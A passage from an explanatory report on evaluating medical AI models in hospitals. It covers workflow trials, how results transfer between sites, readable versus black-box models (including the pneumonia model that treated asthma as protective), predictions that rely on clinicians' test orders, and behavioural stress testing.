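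A company can define the intended use of a product built on the model, instead of the model itself. The product might accept only notes from adult primary care visits and return only warnings about possible mistakes. These limits are harder to enforce if the product has a text box, because a user can move from checking a prescription to asking about a newborn without realising that the new question is outside the intended use. The company could program the product to decline such questions, but it would then have to test how reliably the product does so. A hospital could also review a sample of questions to learn what staff use the product for.

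### Why a combined result is hard to transfer

A workflow trial measures the combined effect of the AI and the workflow around it, without showing which part produced that effect. A hospital with different patients, staff or resources therefore can't tell how much those differences would change the result.

Studies of AI that looks for clots on routine scans have found different effects on reporting time. Thompson and colleagues cite one in which the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148 minutes. Another found no significant change. A third hospital can't tell from these results which effect it would see, but it can't save five days if its radiologists already report routine scans within an hour.

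Separate measurements are more useful. Suppose a trial hospital misses 13 of 200 septic patients, with the sensitivity (s), catch rate (c) and share of correct flags that nobody acts on (f) in the first row below. A second hospital runs the model silently on its own patients, tests its staff in a simulation and counts how many flags they could handle in a shift. It can then use the missed-case formula to estimate its own result:

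| | s | c | f | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial hospital | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 13 |
| Second hospital | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 40 |
| Second hospital with a better model | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 35 |
| Second hospital with enough staff to act on flags | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 24 |

If the second hospital's staff would miss 40 patients without the model, installing it would prevent no misses. By the same calculation, adding staff would prevent 16 misses and improving the model only five, so staffing is probably the first thing to fix.

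A clinic can sometimes adjust a published result to fit its own patients without retesting the model. Mansuri and colleagues found a sensitivity of 89.7% for acute clots and 65.3% for older ones. About 88% of the clots in their data were acute. A clinic where only half the clots are acute should expect a sensitivity of about 78%, if the model detects each type as well there as it did in the study.

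Thompson and colleagues used this approach to predict the time saved in Chicago. Another hospital could make the same kind of prediction from its own image archive, as long as it also records how many radiologists are available.

The parts can affect one another, so these estimates are only a starting point. After making one, a hospital should still watch a small group of staff use the system with real patients.

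### Finding the part that needs a new trial

Suppose some hospitals in a trial received alerts for patients with scores above 60, and the others received no alerts. A hospital may later want to use a different threshold or a newer model. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) works out how much of the trial still applies.

If a new hospital wants alerts only above 70, the trial already has outcomes for patients above 70 with alerts and for patients below 70 without them. But if the hospital wants alerts above 50, the trial doesn't show how an alert affects patients who score between 50 and 60. If they make up 8% of all patients, the hospital can at best narrow its estimate of overall survival to a range of eight percentage points, because anywhere from none to all of them might survive. A new trial could focus on those patients.

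This reasoning depends on how staff behave. Chen and Oberst assume that patients do at least as well when the same output comes from a more accurate model. This assumption could fail if a better model makes staff careless. They also assume that when no alert appears, staff act as if there were no model. The omission trust that Karraz and Shahin describe would violate this second assumption.

A trial can test for omission trust by comparing patients in the AI group who got no alert with patients in the other group for whom the model would also have given no alert. If these AI-group patients do worse, the absence of an alert may itself be causing harm.

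*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes a related way to test updates. Researchers reuse outcomes from the earlier trial for patients on whom the old and new models agree, so they need fewer new patients. Both methods were designed for model updates. Applying them to a new hospital also requires assuming that its patients and staff respond like those in the trial.

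### Does every hospital have to start afresh?

There are good reasons to test everything again. Ostermayer and colleagues conclude that each hospital needs to validate prediction models itself. Wong and colleagues recommend the same for Epic's second sepsis model, because the threshold needed to reach a given sensitivity varied widely between health systems. A hospital in Houston that had relied on published results for Epic's first model would have greatly overestimated how well it would perform there.

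Most hospitals can't start afresh by repeating every trial, because they treat too few patients to detect a change in rare harms. Doing so would also ignore evidence that carries over. Sepsis Watch ranked patients well in four new departments without retraining. Epic's second model, which hospitals train on their own records, had an AUROC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham, close to the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported for three other health systems.

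Checking the separate parts locally is much more practical. Wadsworth, one of Summa's smaller departments, had 12,737 visits in two years. If sepsis was as common there as in the rest of the system, the department would see about 100 septic patients in six months, enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about eight percentage points. A simulation could test the staff during the same period.

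A full new trial makes more sense when a hospital moves the model to a different step in the workflow. For example, trials in which radiologists read every scan can't show how many patients would come to harm if the hospital left scans unread.

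## What can examining the model add to testing the workflow?

None of the tests described so far requires knowing why the model gave a particular score. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether hospitals need to know this. The disagreement matters most for errors that a trial would find late or not at all.

### The case for judging a model by its results

Defenders of opaque models argue that good test results matter more than an explanation. Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also followed convincing theories that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed taking more tissue would stop the cancer from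 returning. Trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked as well. Defenders add that doctors often can't fully explain their own judgments, and that a readable but less accurate model would miss more diagnoses.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) gives this view a philosophical basis called computational reliabilism. On this account, a doctor is justified in believing a result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma's example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Evidence of its reliability can come from comparing its answers with known solutions and real data, checking that its results aren't artefacts of how it was built, its past successes and failures, and expert judgment.

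They also doubt that a second program can make an opaque model understandable. The program might draw a heat map or a decision tree, but the doctor would then need a reason to believe that the picture matches what the model does. Supporters hope that explanations will build trust among staff, make decisions transparent and reduce bias. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to achieve this for decisions about individual patients, so the reassurance they offer is false.

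Doctors can disagree about what to do even when an algorithm's result is reliable. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both want to keep the baby safe, and more accurate predictions wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

### The case for readable models

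Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also thinks explanations of opaque models are unreliable, but draws the opposite conclusion. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler one must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of patients, a doctor can't tell whether the current patient is among the other 10%. Heat maps also show which parts of an image the model used, but not how it used them. In Rudin's example, the heat maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" for the same photograph look almost identical.

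Rudin wants developers to build models that people can read from the start. Rudin argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age and blood pressure, contrary to the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) offers some support, finding that machine learning hasn't consistently outperformed well-designed statistical models, particularly in small, poorly validated or biased studies.

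Readability can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. The argument is weaker for scans and free text, which don't come as a short list of meaningful features. Rudin thinks some forms of readability are possible for images too, but admits they are much harder to define.

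### How far the comparison with drugs holds

An old trial of aspirin is still useful because every tablet contains the same active molecule, but a supplier can change a model and keep its name, so earlier results may not apply to the current version. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection to Durán and Jongsma. A hospital can partly answer it by using a locked version, like the one in the IDx-DR trial.

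A locked model can become wrong when people change the circumstances it depends on. In an example from Véliz and colleagues, a cancer model correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of more serious disease. Five years later the factory has closed, but the model still treats its neighbours as high-risk, and some of them have surgery they don't need. Drugs can also lose their effect, as when bacteria become resistant, but few drugs depend as heavily as models do on local conditions and record-keeping. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials can reveal this kind of overtreatment, which supports testing the workflow as well as examining the model.

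Models can also fail abruptly. Doctors usually expect a slightly larger dose of a drug to have a slightly larger effect, but a small change in a model's input can sharply change its output. A model can also assign high confidence to a wrong prediction about a kind of patient missing from its training data. Drugs can fail abruptly too, as when penicillin kills someone with an undiscovered allergy. COMPOSER doesn't score unusual patients, which works a little like a warning on a drug's label.

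A risk score can help a patient only if somebody responds to it, whereas a drug acts on the body whether or not the doctor trusts it. Trials in real use are therefore even more important for models than for drugs. Results so far give little reason to skip them. McCradden and colleagues cite systematic reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials did no better than standard care.

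A model is much easier to examine than a drug in one respect. Researchers can run it on the records of 10,000 of last year's patients, change one input and run it again, without involving the patients, whereas they can't find out what a new drug would have done to those people. Doctors used aspirin without an explanation because nobody had one, but that doesn't justify skipping an afternoon's test of a model.

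### The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

The best-known argument for readable models in medicine comes from an American project of the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

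The project also tested a less accurate system that produced readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. Without it, their risk would have been much higher. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, some patients with asthma could have died as a result.

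The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it but couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and therefore looked safe to send home. The researchers decided to continue only with models they could read, such as logistic regression, in which they could change the weight for asthma.

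An accuracy test wouldn't have exposed the problem. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk will look right on the test records, because those patients had intensive care too. Raising the prediction to 20% would make the model safer for deciding whom to admit, but would lower its measured accuracy.

Whether the prediction is an error depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the original model good for health insurers, who need to predict outcomes under existing care, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. Some defenders of opaque models therefore reasonably read the story as a warning about using a model for the wrong purpose rather than about readability. Somebody still has to notice the mismatch, though,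 and here the researchers noticed it because they could read the rule.

### What a readable model revealed

Caruana and colleagues returned to the data two decades later with a more accurate kind of readable model. It has a separate graph for each of 46 features, showing how much each value raises or lowers the patient's risk score. The model adds these amounts to a baseline, along with the effects of ten pairs of features, and converts the total into a probability:

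probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A doctor can check each step of the calculation. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. Being under 50 subtracts about 0.25 from the baseline, and being 85 or older adds about 0.35. If everything else is average, the predicted risk is about 8% for the younger patient and 14% for the older one.

The readable model had an AUROC of 0.857 on 4,352 test patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so making the model readable reduced accuracy little, if at all.

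The asthma pattern appeared again. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients sought help sooner or got more aggressive treatment. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s neural network had also learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease. The researchers had worried about hidden problems like these, but nobody knew of them at the time because the rule-based system had produced no rules about them.

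Reading a model still requires judgment. Its graphs show correlations, and Caruana and colleagues wanted further investigation before changing the model's effects for chest pain or lung disease. An expert who mistakes a genuine effect for an error and changes it could make the model worse. Some models are also too large for anyone to study term by term. Their paper describes one for predicting hospital readmissions that has more than 4,000 terms.

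### Would a trial have found the asthma problem?

Imagine a trial with 4,000 pneumonia patients, half of them treated at hospitals that send home anyone the neural network scores as low-risk. Each group includes 100 patients with asthma. At the death rates above, 20 patients with asthma die in the AI group and five in the other. If about 11% of all patients die under usual care, there are roughly 235 deaths in the AI group and 220 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the model also saved 15 patients without asthma, the totals would be equal.

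The researchers could find the problem by comparing only the patients with asthma, since chance would rarely produce 20 deaths against five. But they would have to think of asthma beforehand. If they compared patients on each of the 46 features separately and applied the usual strict correction for multiple tests, even this difference would narrowly miss significance. Either way, 15 more patients would have died because of a problem that a doctor could have seen on a graph.

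Doctors might well prevent most of these deaths, because they know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If they overruled the model for 80 of the 100 patients, there would be about three extra deaths, too few for this trial to detect. The hospital could reasonably call the workflow fairly safe. The risk would rise if staff came to trust the model more, or if another hospital let the software discharge patients automatically.

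Caruana (2017) points out that collecting the data needed to teach the model the true risk of asthma would be unethical, because hospitals would have to withhold care from patients known to need it. A trial of the uncorrected model could also have led hospitals to withhold needed care from patients with asthma, though unintentionally.

### Predictions that rely on doctors' suspicions

The pneumonia data also showed a lower predicted risk for patients who hadn't had a common blood test of kidney function, presumably because doctors didn't order the test for people who looked well. A model can therefore predict illness partly from signs that a doctor is worried, such as a test order.

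Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how well models perform using such information. They trained models on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, using basic patient details and the hospital's charges for the first day. The charges showed, for example, that a doctor had ordered a troponin test for a possible heart attack, but the data included no test results, vital signs or notes. The table compares the models' AUROC with that of published models that used full medical records.

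| Prediction | From basic details and charges | From full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The published models came from two other hospitals, so the gaps are only approximate. The comparison shows that the full-record models could have got much of their accuracy from doctors' actions, but it doesn't prove that they did. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose that a model should beat the figures in the middle column before anyone claims that it can guide doctors. They also describe how a weaker model could mislead a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal. The model still gives a high risk because the doctor ordered the test, so the doctor may run more tests in case the model has detected something.

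*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) asks developers and hospitals to answer two questions before deployment. The first is whether the information the model's accuracy depends on exists when staff most need help. The second is whether anyone has shown that the model still works without that information, for example earlier in the illness or at a hospital that orders fewer tests.

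Ordinary checks don't answer these questions. Developers routinely check for data leakage, where a model uses information from after the time of its prediction. A test order already in the record passes this check. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test at 2:05 p.m., the model raises an alert at 3:00, and the patient meets the definition of sepsis at 6:00. The evaluation counts this as three hours' warning, but the alert came 55 minutes after the doctor ordered the test.

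A trial of the workflow would probably find that such alerts did little good, without showing why. The hospital might blame its nurses or lower the alert threshold, when the problem was that doctors already suspected what the alerts flagged. The model might still be useful for ranking patients who are already under investigation. Relying on it to start investigations would be dangerous, because if doctors waited for an alert before ordering tests, the model would lack the information it needs to raise one.

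### Testing whether the doctor knew first

A hospital can check for this problem using the model's past scores and the times of orders in its own records. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing in advance a visible sign that staff had recognised the illness, such as the first note of a suspected infection or the first order for a blood culture. The evaluator then measures accuracy using only the predictions made before that sign appeared.

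Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 septic patients before they meet the definition of sepsis, but 50 of the flags come after a doctor has ordered cultures. The usual count gives a sensitivity of 80%, but counting only the flags that came before doctors suspected infection gives 30%.

Results for Epic's two sepsis models show why each version needs its own test. Yang and colleagues cite figures for an early version, which had an AUROC of 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the evaluators excluded predictions made after the first evidence that doctors were planning treatment. Wong and colleagues did a similar test on version 2, counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Its AUROC across the four health systems fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, so most of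 its ability to rank patients didn't depend on those orders.

The test can leave some suspicion in the data, because a worried nurse may measure a patient's blood pressure more often long before anyone orders a culture. Some orders are also routine and don't reflect suspicion. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the analysis with other signs of recognition. They also warn that excluding later predictions changes the mix of patients, so a drop in accuracy doesn't directly measure how much the model depended on doctors.

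A developer who claims that a model recognises deterioration before staff do needs stronger evidence. In an example from Yang and colleagues, reviewers judge whether patients are recovering normally three days after pancreatic surgery, using only what was in the record at 6 a.m. and without knowing who later developed complications. The evaluator can then compare when reviewers could have recognised the problem, when the model flagged it and when staff responded. The model has to run silently during this test, because its flags would otherwise affect how soon staff respond. The method is only a proposal, and the expert reviews would be expensive.

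### Explanations for clinicians

Explanations shown at the bedside have the weakest support. Jabbour and colleagues found that such explanations didn't significantly protect clinicians from a biased model. *To explain or not to explain?*, a 2022 review, had already cited experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

Recent reviews also report problems with explainability methods. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) finds that current methods can be unstable, may not match the model's actual logic, and lack sufficient clinical validation. One likely reason, given in *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth* (2026), is that common methods mainly serve developers and data scientists. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) also calls existing approaches unsatisfactory,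 but expresses hope that better ones will let doctors work out which factors decided an output.

Clinicians may have more use for information about where a model fails than for explanations of its predictions. McCradden and colleagues describe research in which clinicians often felt no need to know how a model reached its predictions, but held mistaken beliefs about what it could do. If tests showed that a sepsis model does badly in patients on dialysis, telling clinicians this could correct such a belief without explaining individual scores.

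Developers should also disclose some of the choices built into a model. Véliz and colleagues imagine an opaque program that recommends chemotherapy. The patient can't tell whether it was designed to put a longer life ahead of less pain, and a trial that measured only survival wouldn't reveal this either. The developer could state what the program is designed to maximise, even if nobody can trace its calculations.

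### Inspection by developers and auditors

Developers and auditors have more time than a doctor at the bedside and can study the whole model, its training data and its code. The pneumonia case is good evidence that this can prevent harm, but that model had 46 meaningful features. Inspecting the data also helps when nobody can interpret the model, as it did for the kidney model that failed its first silent trial.

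There is much less evidence that inspecting the inner workings of today's large medical models makes patients safer. One response is to limit what the opaque part of a system does. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a core of readable clinical rules. Language models would check the rules' output against the patient's circumstances, and people would review the riskiest cases. Auditors could read the rules even if they couldn't read the language models. The paper reports no trial of the design, and the language models could still make harmful suggestions.

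### Stress tests from the outside

A behavioural stress test changes a model's inputs and checks whether its outputs change sensibly. A hospital can do this without access to the model's internals, as long as the supplier lets it run the model on altered records. The hospital might delete a laboratory result, enter a weight in pounds instead of kilograms or describe the same symptoms in different words. A tester could reword each case hundreds of times to look for contradictions like the one Bean and colleagues found in a chatbot's advice about a brain bleed.

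This kind of test could probably have exposed the asthma problem in the neural network. The tester would change "no asthma" to "asthma" in thousands of records and see whether the predicted risk fell. Doing the same for every yes-or-no feature would produce a short list of illnesses that appeared to protect patients, and a doctor could review it in an hour.

Stress tests find only the problems that the testers' changes happen to trigger. The 46 features alone form 1,035 pairs, and a language model can receive an unlimited variety of text. Some altered records also describe patients who are very unlikely to exist, such as someone with severe asthma and no history of treatment for it, so a strange output for them may not matter in practice.

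Finding a fault from the outside is also easier than fixing it. In a readable model, an expert can change the effect of asthma directly. Removing asthma from an opaque model's inputs may not work, because the retrained model could learn much of the same pattern from wheezing, which was also in the pneumonia data. A hospital that has bought the model usually can't retrain it, but it can change the workflow, for example by having a doctor assess every pneumonia patient with asthma for admission regardless of the score.
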